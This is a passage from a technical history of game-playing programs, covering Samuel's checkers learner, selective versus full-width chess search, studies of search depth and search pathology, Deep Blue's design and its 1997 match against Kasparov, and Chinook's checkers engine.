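The press reported the 1962 win as a computer's victory over a master, and later claims went further. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be "completely decidable" within ten years. In 1979 Richard Restak's book *The Brain: The Last Frontier* described an improved version of Samuel's program as virtually unbeatable, even by champions. The Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* still ranks Nealey fourth in the nation.

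Samuel had never claimed to have solved checkers. His 1967 paper stated that the program could not beat the best players, and he later apologised in a letter for the trouble caused by the misunderstanding. Schaeffer and Lake blame the misunderstanding for moving research from checkers to chess. It was probably not the only reason, since chess had attracted Shannon, Turing and others long before 1962, but it did affect funding. When Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency in 1992 why it had rejected his checkers proposal, the reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" The University of Alberta announced an actual solution in 2007.

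### What later programs kept

Temporal-difference learning, the method that trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon through self-play in the 1990s, developed from Samuel's comparison of earlier and later scores. TD-Gammon also learned from the final result of each game, whereas Samuel's program used the result only to help decide whether Beta should copy Alpha, not to update the weights. Samuel's approach had less influence in checkers itself, where Chinook's developers got better results by setting the weights by hand.

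Checkers masters complained that Samuel's program had no lasting strategy, because it treated every position as a new problem. Samuel tried doubling the influence of the signature tables that showed the program's greatest strength and weakness, hoping it would pursue the same aims for several moves. The results were disappointing, so he dropped the idea.

The program also never invented a feature. It could choose, weight and combine the ones on Samuel's list, but the list was limited because he was not a very good player and the champions he consulted could not put most of what they knew into words. In 1967 he wrote that a program able to generate its own features seemed as far off as it had in 1959.

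## Why did chess programs stop choosing which moves to consider?

Shannon expected strong chess programs to examine only selected moves, and most of the leading programs of the 1960s did. In 1973 the programmers of the American computer champion had their program examine every legal move instead. Over the next ten years most of their strongest rivals did the same.

### Seven plausible moves

By 1957, Alex Bernstein and three colleagues at IBM had a chess program that played complete games. In each position, it worked through a fixed list of questions, such as whether the king was in check, whether either side could win material, whether castling was possible and whether a knight or bishop could come into play. It collected moves that answered these questions until it had seven. It chose replies the same way, looking four plies ahead, and scored the 2,401 end positions. Each move took about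 eight minutes. The program might never consider a strong move that answered none of the early questions.

Bernstein had rejected McCarthy's advice to prune, and so lost most of what he gained by selection. With 30 legal moves per position and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta would score 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799 end positions at four plies, fewer than Bernstein's program scored while ignoring three-quarters of the moves. A selective program that also used alpha-beta, with seven moves per position, would score only 97 end positions at four plies in the best case, and could search about 75% deeper than a full-width one for the same work.

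A program that considers only some of the moves risks discarding one that matters. Suppose it keeps the best move in 95% of positions. If its mistakes are independent, it keeps every move in a line of six best moves only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

Newell, Shaw and Simon described a different kind of selection in 1958. They organised their program around goals, such as keeping the king safe, staying level in material, controlling the centre and developing the pieces. Each goal had its own routine for proposing moves. The centre-control routine, for example, proposed advancing the two middle pawns. The program then checked each proposal against all the goals with a short search. It compared moves on the most important goal first and used the others only to break ties, so it never gave up a piece for a better centre. It could also stop at the first satisfactory move instead of looking for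 the best one.

This was closer to planning than anything Shannon or Turing had worked out in detail, because every move had a stated purpose. But the program was slow, played weakly and completed few games.

An early sign that selecting moves might be a mistake came in 1966 and 1967, when a program from Stanford and MIT played four games by telegraph against one from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. The American program considered only four moves at the first ply and fewer at later ones, while the Soviet program considered every legal move. The Soviet program drew the two games in which it searched three plies and won the two in which it searched five.

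At MIT, Richard Greenblatt and two colleagues wrote Mac Hack, the best selective program of the decade. In tournaments it considered up to 15 moves at each of the first two plies, nine at the next two and seven at the fifth, choosing them with about 50 rules of thumb. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, rated it better than every earlier program and most casual players. Mac Hack's lists of moves were much longer than Bernstein's, so it was less likely to miss a good move but saved less work.

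### Chess 4.0

Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, engineering students at Northwestern University, started a chess program in their spare time in 1968. David Slate, a physics graduate student, joined them the next year. Their program, called Chess, won the first three North American computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972, without losing a game.

In passages quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin rated the 1972 version, Chess 3.6, as a low class C player, which is below the average tournament competitor. They expected its luck to run out in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders". It used one crude evaluation function both to score the positions where the search stopped and to pick the best few moves earlier in the tree, so it was likely to discard sacrifices. The code was so messy that they had trouble finding the evaluation function in the listing.

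In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin rewrote their chess program from scratch. They had been unhappy with its move selector for years, and a suggestion by Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern, led them to replace it with full-width search, "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", which considers every legal move. Chess 4.0 and its successors offset much of the extra work with methods that Marsland later measured, including iterative deepening and a transposition table. Full-width search also made mistakes easier to trace, because if the program missed a good move within its search depth, it must have scored some position badly.

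The new program won the 1973 championship with three wins and a draw. In January 1974 it played in a tournament with 50 people at Northwestern and scored 4½ out of 6. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, gives its performance rating as 1736, one class above the level its programmers had given for Chess 3.6. Six games are not many, and full-width search was not the only change, since Slate and Atkin had also rewritten the whole program and added a library of 5,000 opening positions.

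Selective programs could still win. At the first world computer championship, in Stockholm in 1974, Northwestern's Chess 4.0 was the favourite but lost to the selective program Chaos. The Soviet program Kaissa won the title. The Northwestern program won the next championship, in Toronto in 1977, when it was running on a much faster computer.

### Levy's bet and the faster machines

In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy and the British researcher Donald Michie £250 each that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Other researchers later joined, raising the total to £1,250. Levy became an international master, the title below grandmaster, soon after making the bet.

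By 1978 the bet was no longer safe. That year Chess 4.6 won a human tournament in Minnesota with five wins in five games. It also beat the US champion, Walter Browne, in an exhibition where he played many opponents at once.

Levy met Chess 4.7 in Toronto that summer. In most games he kept the position quiet and waited for the program to weaken itself. In the fourth he tried a sharp gambit and lost, the first time a computer had beaten an international master under tournament conditions. He won the match 3½–1½ and collected his money. (*Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the score as 4½–1½, but the match ended after five games. It also names Newell instead of Michie.) Levy's tactics exploited the main weakness of full-width search, its lack of long-term aims, but worked less well as the programs searched deeper.

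Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine with special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions. It could examine about 160,000 positions a second. In 1980 it tied for first place with Chaos at the third world championship and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this win perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge, though a playoff is a very small sample. In 1983 Belle earned a US master rating and a $5,000 prize for being the first program to do so.

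Robert Hyatt's team, which wrote the 1983 world champion Cray Blitz, started with a selective program that discarded some moves in every position. According to Marsland, the time this saved was often not worth the risk. When the team got access to a Cray supercomputer, they could examine every move and still keep the chess knowledge in their evaluation function that was slow to compute.

Even Hans Berliner, who had described the horizon effect and written a selective program, turned to fast hardware. With Carl Ebeling at Carnegie Mellon University, he built Hitech, which used a separate chip for each square of the board to generate moves. Hitech also had circuits for recognising patterns, so it combined knowledge with speed. At the 1986 world championship it lost to Cray Blitz from a better position, and four programs finished level. Marsland's program, Awit, stayed selective, and its best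 result was a tie for second place in 1983.

In *From Minimax to Manhattan*, Marsland and Yngvi Björnsson blamed the early programs' poor play on selective search that often missed good moves. Many AI researchers remained uneasy about what had replaced it. At an artificial intelligence conference, the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991) included a complaint that speed and playing strength were too closely correlated. A team could gain more by making its move generator 10% faster than by spending years on a program that learned.

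### PARADISE and its plans

David Wilkins made the strongest case for planning in chess at Stanford University in the late 1970s. His program, PARADISE ("pattern recognition applied to directing search"), looked for winning combinations in sharp middle-game positions. Wilkins (1979) reported in *Using Plans in Chess* that its search trees contained only tens of positions, when full-width programs were examining many thousands.

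PARADISE contained about 200 hand-written rules, each linking a pattern on the board to an idea. For instance, if an enemy piece had to guard two others, the idea might be to capture one of the two. A rule could also set a subgoal. If a rook would win material by reaching a certain square but a knight was in the way, PARADISE used another set of rules to find useful ways to move the knight.

The program combined these ideas into a plan with branches for the opponent's replies. A plan might run as follows:

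1. Move the knight out of the rook's way, with a threat that Black has to answer.
2. Move the rook safely to a square where it checks the king and also attacks a rook behind it.
3. When the king moves, take the rook.

The search then tested whether the plan worked. As long as Black replied as expected, the program followed the plan, so it did not have to analyse each new position from scratch or consider White's other moves. When a reply spoiled the plan, the program used the reason for the failure to suggest a repair. For example, if a Black bishop captured the rook on its new square, PARADISE could look for a way to block or remove the bishop first.

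Since each position led to so few others, Wilkins did not need a depth limit. PARADISE found combinations as deep as 19 plies, more than twice the depth that Belle reached a few years later. A full-width search to 19 plies, with perfect move ordering and 35 moves per position, would have had to score nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ end positions (about 35¹⁰ + 35⁹). The comparison overstates PARADISE's advantage, because combinations consist largely of checks and captures, and a full-width program searches many of those lines more deeply than others.

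Wilkins tested PARADISE on positions from Fred Reinfeld's puzzle book *Win at Chess*. A puzzle solver knows there is a winning combination to find, but most positions in a real game contain none. PARADISE had no comparable rules for quiet positions, openings or endgames, where plans are vaguer and the opponent has many reasonable replies. Wilkins would have had to write rules for all of these before the program could play full games well, and a gap in any of them could lose a game. Matching patterns also took far longer per position than running a simple evaluation function. Meanwhile, full-width programs solved more of the same puzzles as computers got faster, with no new rules.

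### How much is another ply worth?

In a 1982 experiment, Thompson measured the value of searching deeper by having Belle play itself. He used six versions of the machine that differed only in search depth, from three plies to eight. Each version played 20 games against the one that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored only 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version.

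Chess ratings convert such scores into points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76%. Each extra ply was worth an average of 246 points, and Thompson found no sign that the gain was shrinking. This fitted a rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points, since one more ply multiplied the work by about 5.5, or nearly two and a half doublings.

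Thompson and Condon followed this with 300 games in 1983. Versions searching four to nine plies each played 20 games against every other version, and each extra ply added an average of 217 points. The gains now seemed to shrink a little from six plies onwards. Thompson later recalled roughly calculating at the time that searching 12 or 13 plies would be enough to compete for the world title.

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, showed how little one can conclude from 20 games. If a player scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error is √(w(1 − w)/n). The five-ply Belle scored 14½ out of 20, or 72.5%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore 53% to 92%, equivalent to an advantage of about 20 to 425 rating points. The formula somewhat overstates the uncertainty because it treats every draw as half a win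 and half a loss. The five-ply version was very probably stronger, but the match had too few games to determine whether the next ply would be worth more or less. Later experiments with Hitech and the chess program Phoenix, which put a ply at about 200 to 230 points, had the same problem.

To settle the matter, Heinz ran seven matches between versions of Fritz 6, one of the best commercial programs of the time, with at least 1,050 games in each:

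| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper version won | Draws | Deeper version lost | Deeper version's score | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 71% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 73% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 69% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 66% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 66% | 112 |
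| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 64% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 62% | 84 |

By the last match, an extra ply was worth only half as much as at the start. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that the gains from extra depth diminish. Most of the change came from draws, which became more common as both versions improved. Of the games that weren't drawn, the deeper version won about 80% in nearly every match and 75% in the last.

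Fritz did not examine every move to the stated depth, because programs had by then returned to selecting moves, but in a safer way. Programs of this generation used a quick search to test whether a line was worth pursuing, whereas Bernstein's had rejected moves by their appearance. In such programs, each extra ply adds less strength but also takes less time to search. One reply to jack512 in the online discussion *Computer Chess Strength* put the gain in recent programs at only about 50 points per ply, but added that an extra ply often took less than twice the time.

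Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, suggested why earlier experiments had missed the decline in returns from deeper search. Chess programs still made many errors, and games between two versions of the same program ran unusually long, so the weaker version had many chances to go wrong. If the deeper version finds a decisive improvement on 5% of its moves, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 60 moves. If the rate drops to 2%, the chance is still 70%. Large falls in the benefit per move can therefore produce much smaller falls in match scores. For this reason, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, called the apparently constant gains in chess misleading.

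Searching deeper kept changing the programs' choices. In 1997 Hyatt and Monroe Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From the ninth ply on, each new ply still changed its preferred move about 15–17% of the time. But a new choice is not always much better than the old one. In 2007 Guid and Bratko used three programs to study more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that how quickly the returns from deeper search diminished depended on how even the position was and how good the program's evaluation function was.

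Deeper search reached diminishing returns sooner in checkers than in chess. Schaeffer's team played versions of Chinook against versions that searched two plies less, from seven plies against five up to 21 against 19. The deeper version's advantage shrank as both searched further. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993), in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, argued that Chinook was already close to the point where searching deeper would not be worth the extra computation. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, objected that matches of 40 games left an error of 5 or 6 percentage points, too large to support the claim. He repeated the experiment with his own program and thought the conclusion was right anyway.

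Even with the extra plies, Chinook could miss a long-term danger. In a 1990 exhibition match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, it made a losing move on its tenth turn. Schaeffer reported in *Checkers* that Tinsley immediately saw a three-stage plan that Chinook could not prevent. Chinook was searching at least 15 plies and did not detect the danger until 34 plies after its mistake. At two extra plies per hardware improvement, it would have taken a very long time for search to become deep enough to find Tinsley's plan. Schaeffer concluded that the program needed better knowledge of long-term consequences.

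### When looking further ahead makes play worse

In some games, deeper minimax search gives worse decisions, not just smaller improvements. Dana Nau, who later helped develop the planning program for bridge, showed this in his 1979 doctoral thesis at Duke University. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Dana S. Nau*, searching further in these games makes the choice "more and more random". Don Beal, a computer scientist in London, published a similar result in 1980. Researchers call the effect search pathology.

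A simple model shows how it happens. Every position has two legal moves, and the player to move either can force a win or is lost. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. If the share of won positions, w, is the same at every depth, then w = 1 − w², so w is 61.8%. Now give the program an evaluation function that misjudges 10% of positions at random, and let it search one ply:

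| Position | Share of positions | When the search is wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 38.2% | It misjudges at least one of the two resulting positions | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Won by one move only | 47.2% | It misjudges the position after the winning move but not the other | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Won by either move | 14.6% | It misjudges both | 0.1² = 1% |

Weighted by how common each case is, the error rate is 11.7%, so the program would have done better not to search at all. Repeating the calculation gives 14.1% at two plies, 16.0% at three and 19.3% at four. Minimax takes the most extreme score, so a single wrong score can make a lost position look won. A deeper search scores more positions, so minimax has more wrong scores to choose from.

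This seems to contradict Thompson's results, but the model treats the two positions after a move as unrelated, as if one player could be winning in the first and losing in the second for no reason. In chess, a player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most sensible moves.

Suppose instead that White is winning in all four positions at the end of a two-ply search, again with two moves per position and a 10% error rate. For each White move, the search goes wrong if it misjudges the position after either Black reply, a 19% chance. It misjudges the whole position only if it goes wrong on both White moves, a 0.19² = 3.6% chance. If White is losing in all four, the error rate is 2.0%. In both cases, searching two plies cuts the 10% error rate by more than half, because the program now has several scores to judge the position by.

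Nau tested this explanation in 1982 with a game in which two players take turns cutting a board of ones and zeros in half and discarding one half, until the number on the last square decides the winner. Deeper search made play worse when he filled the board at random, but improved it when he made nearby squares tend to match. Beal and the Slovenian researchers Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams also found that minimax helps when neighbouring positions have similar values.

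Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, considered two other explanations in 1983. One was that evaluation functions become more accurate near the end of a game, so a deeper search uses better scores. Pearl calculated that, to overcome the errors, accuracy would have to rise much more steeply with each ply than it does in ordinary games. He gave more weight to traps, meaning blunders that end the game early. A program that searches far enough to find a checkmate gets an exact score instead of an estimate. Chess has many such traps, and losing a queen for nothing is close to being one.

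These explanations apply to chess on average, but not to every position. In 2010 Nau, Bratko, Gams and two colleagues tested real games and found situations in two chess endgames where a deeper search was more likely to choose the wrong move.

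## How did Deep Blue beat Kasparov?

Deep Blue searched faster than any earlier chess machine, but it lost its first match against Garry Kasparov in 1996. Before the 1997 rematch, its builders doubled its speed and spent most of their time improving its chess knowledge.

### From a student project to IBM

Feng-hsiung Hsu began the project in 1985 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, where he fitted a refined version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip. Murray Campbell, another student, was already working on Berliner's Hitech, which used 64 chips to generate moves. Campbell recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that Hsu's team had no faculty member and scrounged parts from around the department. The team's first machine, ChipTest, searched quickly but evaluated positions crudely. Its successor, Deep Thought, beat the Danish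 grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, the first time a computer had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament game.

IBM hired part of the team in 1989. That October, Kasparov easily won a two-game exhibition match against Deep Thought. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) estimated how much faster a machine would have to be to equal him. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's, and they added 200 points because he had studied its games. At about 200 points per extra ply, the machine needed to search roughly three plies deeper. Each extra ply took about six times as much work, so the machine would have to search 6³ = 216 times as fast. Deep Thought examined 700,000 positions a second, so the target was about 150 million. The estimate assumed that each extra ply would continue to add as much strength, an assumption that Heinz's experiments later made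 doubtful.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, listed the machines that followed one another:

| Machine | First played | Chess chips | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue (1996) | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |

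### The 1996 defeat

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. After four games the score was 2–2. In the fifth, Deep Blue's team turned down Kasparov's offer of a draw and the machine lost. In the sixth, Kasparov slowly shut in Deep Blue's pieces until it had no useful moves, and he won the match 4–2.

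Hsu (1999) concluded that speed was not enough, because a human opponent learns a machine's weaknesses during a match. In 1984 Levy had beaten Cray Blitz 4–0 by learning its weaknesses, although Hsu considered the two about equally strong. For the rematch with Kasparov, Hsu therefore redesigned the chess chip to hold as much knowledge as possible and made the weights easy to change from software.

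The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who had beaten a small version of Deep Blue 2–0 before the 1996 match, now joined the team full-time and played test games to expose the machine's weaknesses. Partly in response to his games and Kasparov's, the team increased the number of features the chip recognised from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. They also more than doubled the number of chips, but left most of the search alone because they considered it good enough.

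### Searching with 480 chips

The 1997 machine was an IBM computer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. IBM's paper *Deep Blue* gives the number of processors as 32. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need to run about 100 billion instructions a second to match one chip.

Together, the chips could in theory search about a billion positions a second. In the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million a second in searches longer than a minute. It lost speed because alpha-beta is hard to divide among processors. The algorithm skips many branches by comparing them with the best alternative found so far, but another processor may still be evaluating that alternative. Campbell and his colleagues estimated that the full system ran at about 8% efficiency in positions full of captures and threats, and 12%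 in quiet ones. At those rates, the 480 chips searched about as fast as 40 to 60 chips would at full efficiency.

A typical 12-ply search had three stages:

1. One processor searched the first four plies, which led to about a thousand positions.
2. All 30 processors searched four plies further, which multiplied the number of positions by another thousand.
3. The chips searched the last four plies, followed by a quiescence search of captures and some checks.

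The processors ran software that the team could change at any time, and they used a transposition table. The chips were much faster, but their search was largely fixed and had no transposition table, so the team gave them only short searches. The software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two-thirds of the search depth.

### Deeper along forcing lines

In three minutes, Deep Blue searched every move to an average depth of 12.2 plies and followed some lines much further. The team had decided these deeper searches were necessary after Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, an international master who had clearly looked further ahead than the machine. In Shannon's terms, Deep Blue combined a type A search with a type B search beyond it, which extended important lines instead of rejecting moves at the start.

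Deep Blue had to extend these lines without making the search endless. It gave credit to a side whose move was forced, meaning that the move scored much better than every alternative. A side with only one legal move could get more credit. A side could also get credit for answering a serious threat. To detect threats, the machine let one side pass its turn and checked whether that side then lost quickly.

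The machine counted credit in quarter plies and extended a line only when one side had accumulated at least two plies' worth. It added enough whole plies to bring the credit back to two or below. For example, a side with 2.5 plies of credit received one extra ply, and a side with 3.25 received two. A single forced reply therefore had little effect, but a series of them could lengthen the search considerably. Each side had its own credit, and an extension for one side also reduced the other's. Without this reduction, the search could have grown out of control when both sides kept making forced moves.

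The extensions reduced the depth of Deep Blue's full-width search by about two plies but let it follow some lines to 30 or 40 plies. PARADISE had reached 19 plies by following explicit plans, whereas Deep Blue used general rules about forced moves, without having to represent the purpose of a line.

### Eight thousand features

Like Shannon's formula, Deep Blue's evaluation function added up the values of features. The chip first calculated a quick score from the pieces and the squares they stood on. If this score was high or low enough, the chip stopped there. Otherwise, it scanned the board one file (column) at a time for features such as king safety, trapped pieces and weak pawns. At normal search depths, only about 15% of positions needed this slower calculation.

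The table for rooks shows how detailed the features were. Rooks are usually stronger on files without pawns in their way. For each file, the chip checked:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on it (two possibilities)
- whether a friendly pawn stood on it (two)
- how the opponent blocked or defended it (four)
- how many rooks were on it and not behind their own pawns (three)
- how close it was to the centre (four)

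This gave 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, each with its own value. Another rule gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. Campbell and his colleagues considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue had both rooks lined up behind a pawn by move 25 and did not open the file until move 36. The evaluation function was rewarding the rooks' position all along, so the delay looked to a spectator like a patient plan.

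People chose most of the weights by hand. In his slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu admitted that he had known "close to nothing about chess". Because the weights were adjustable, he only had to know whether a feature mattered, and stronger players could decide later how much. Before each search, a program on the main processor adjusted the values to suit the position.

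Automatic methods played a small part in tuning Deep Blue's evaluation function. One program tried different weights for selected features, and the team re-examined the features whose weights did not settle. Gerald Tesauro, who had written TD-Gammon, contributed a method called comparison training. It showed that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, and the team raised them before the match.

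### Openings and endgames

Benjamin and three other grandmasters built an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and Deep Blue checked every one in overnight searches. For other openings, the machine used an "extended book", which summarised 700,000 grandmaster games. A move received a larger bonus if many strong players had chosen it, if they had played it recently, if it had led to good results or if commentators had praised it.

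The bonus could be worth up to half a pawn. If a move had a bonus of a tenth of a pawn, Deep Blue played it unless its search rated another move more than a tenth of a pawn better. When one move's bonus was far larger than the rest, the machine could play it without searching. In the second game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book, but the extended book kept it within known theory until move 13.

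Deep Blue also had endgame databases, which covered every position with five or fewer pieces and some with six. They made little difference against Kasparov. Only game 4 of the 1997 match came close to needing them, and the chips already contained enough knowledge to recognise the possible draws.

### The 1997 match

Kasparov and Deep Blue played their rematch in New York from May 3 to 11, 1997, for a prize fund of $1.1 million. Schaeffer and Plaat reported in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He planned to avoid early fights, keep the positions quiet and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes.

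| Game | White | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 45 |
| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 45 |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | 48 |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | 56 |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | 49 |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 19 |

The plan worked in game 1. Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, a kind of trade that computers often misjudged, and eventually won by advancing his pawns. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue had missed a draw after the exchange of queens.

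In game 2 Kasparov again chose a slow, closed position, but this time Deep Blue gradually took away his active moves until he resigned.

Kasparov had the better position at some point in each of the next three games but drew all three. In game 3 he opened with an unusual first move to get the machine out of its opening book. He built a dominating position, then gave up a pawn and could not break through. In game 4 he ran short of time and missed at least one win. In game 5 Deep Blue ignored his most dangerous pawn and attacked his king, which forced a draw by repetition. Analysts later found that Kasparov could have won from move 44.

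With the score level, Kasparov lost game 6 in about an hour. On his seventh move he allowed a well-known knight sacrifice, and he never recovered. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said he had chosen the line deliberately because he did not expect a computer to give up a knight without an immediate gain. The sacrifice was probably in Deep Blue's opening book, in which case the deciding game was a poor test of its search.

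Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2875, against Kasparov's 2815, but warned that six games were too few to take the rating seriously. The formula Heinz used gives a 95% range of 19% to 98% for Deep Blue's 58% score. Schaeffer and Plaat believed Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his chances.

### The dispute over game 2

Kasparov's suspicions centred on moves 36 and 37 of game 2. Deep Blue could have moved its queen to b6 and won two pawns. The English grandmaster John Nunn judged that Kasparov could then have pushed a pawn to e4 and gained considerable counterplay. Other programs of the time, including Fritz and Hiarcs, took the pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns on move 36 and put its bishop on e4 on move 37, which stopped Kasparov's pawn from advancing there.

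Kasparov resigned eight moves later. The next day his team told him he could have drawn. The Independent published the line, in which Black moves the queen to e3 and can then keep checking White's king. The draw was slightly beyond Deep Blue's search horizon.

After game 3 Kasparov said that only the world's top players could have found the bishop move. He could not understand how the same machine had missed the draw, and he suggested that people might have chosen some of its moves. *A new era*, by Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, gives other reasons for suspicion. Khodarkovsky was on Kasparov's team, which had noticed that Deep Blue played like an ordinary computer in game 1 but seemed to give little weight to material in game 2. Deep Blue had also spent fifteen minutes on one move, after taking three or four minutes on each of the others.

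Deep Blue could search for a long time because its rules let it continue past its normal time limit if the score of its preferred move fell by 0.15 of a pawn or more, or if a new search left the score in doubt. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the fifteen-minute search came before the bishop move. Deep Blue first preferred the queen move, but that move's score fell, and the bishop move kept the advantage without giving Kasparov counterplay. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place the long search at move 35 instead.

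Campbell and his colleagues also used the position before the bishop move to test their search. Even a small, single-processor version of Deep Blue reached an estimated 29 to 39 plies along its longest lines. The change in style after game 1 may have been partly real, since the team adjusted weights between games, as the rules allowed.

Kasparov asked IBM for printouts of the machine's calculations. In an article published two weeks after the match, he complained that he had still not received all of them. IBM later put the logs on its website. In a reader comment under *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015), Benjamin wrote that the logs show each move as the machine's first choice just before it was played, and that Kasparov had seen them immediately after the match. Other readers objected that IBM could have altered the logs and should have let the machine find the moves again in public.

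Silver reported that three leading engines of 2015 all chose Deep Blue's move 36. One of them, Komodo 8, also found that White would have kept a strong advantage by moving the queen first and the bishop next. So a strong program can find the moves, though this doesn't prove that Deep Blue did. Together with the logs and the search test, these results make human help very unlikely, and nobody has produced direct evidence of any.

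Kasparov had a stronger complaint about how IBM ran the match. The company was his opponent and the sponsor, and it paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat agreed that this arrangement could raise concerns, but pointed out that it had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. He asked for another match under an independent organiser, and IBM declined. In 2016, after reviewing the games for a book, he said he had more respect for the Deep Blue team and a lower opinion of both his own chess and the machine's.

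### Was it brute force?

IBM's page attributes Deep Blue's strength to "brute force computing power". That fairly describes the first dozen plies of the search, which covered nearly every move. The team had considered discarding more moves but saw too little evidence that this was safe. In 2001 they acknowledged that newer pruning methods might have improved the search significantly.

Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Deep Blue improved most between the two matches in how it evaluated positions that computers usually played badly. Greater speed explains only part of the improvement. The 1997 machine was about twice as fast as the one that lost the first match, but each extra ply took about six times as much work, so doubling the speed added only about 0.4 of a ply. By the old rule of thumb, that was worth at most 100 rating points.

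Hsu had more direct evidence from early 1997. A hardware fault had slowed one of the new chips to about the speed of the fastest commercial chess program. The chip played ten games against two of the best commercial programs and won them all. A player rated only 200 points higher than its opponents would win all ten at most about 6% of the time (0.76¹⁰). Hsu cautioned that the chip kept exploiting the same weaknesses in those programs, so the result was weak evidence of how it would do against people.

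Deep Blue's chess knowledge also depended on its special hardware. In an ordinary program, a more detailed evaluation function takes longer to calculate and leaves less time for search. Deep Blue's chips evaluated many features at once, so using more of them did not slow the machine down, and the team largely avoided the choice between speed and knowledge that earlier programmers had faced. The team could change a feature's weight between games but could not easily add a new feature without making another chip.

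Later programs needed far less speed. In Silver's example, Komodo 8 chose Deep Blue's move 36 after examining 686 million positions in two and a quarter minutes, or about 5 million a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's average in the match. ChessBase, which published Silver's article and sold Komodo, had reported in December 2014 that the program could outperform Deep Blue even on a smartphone. Today's best engines are even stronger, and no human can compete with them on equal terms.

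## How did Chinook win the checkers title, and how was checkers solved?

In August 1994, nearly three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Chinook became the first program to hold a world championship in a serious game of skill. It took the title because the champion, Marion Tinsley, fell ill after six drawn games, and it never won a match against him over the board. Its programmers also wanted a program that could not lose, and in 2007 they proved that checkers is a draw when neither side makes a mistake.

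### Chinook's search and evaluation

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. The program consisted of a search algorithm, an evaluation function, endgame databases and a library of openings.

Chinook's search used alpha-beta with iterative deepening, a transposition table and the history heuristic. In 1992 it ran on eight processors and reached a minimum depth of 19 plies on average, following some lines to 40 or more. The 1994 machine had 16 processors, each five times as fast, which added at least two plies. By then the team expected little benefit from searching deeper and tried to improve the program's knowledge instead.

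The evaluation function had about two dozen components, with a separate set of weights for each of four phases of the game. Norman Treloar, a checkers expert, designed most of it. The team often discovered a gap in the function only after Chinook had lost a game because of it. In two games of the 1992 title match, Tinsley got his kings behind Chinook's men and attacked them, a danger the program underestimated. The team added a rule about such "loose men" during the match, as Schaeffer recounted in *Man Versus Machine*, although overnight tests had shown only that it did no harm. Other errors stayed hidden for much longer. Minimax discards most scores on the way back to the root, so a programmer may never notice that one of them is wrong.

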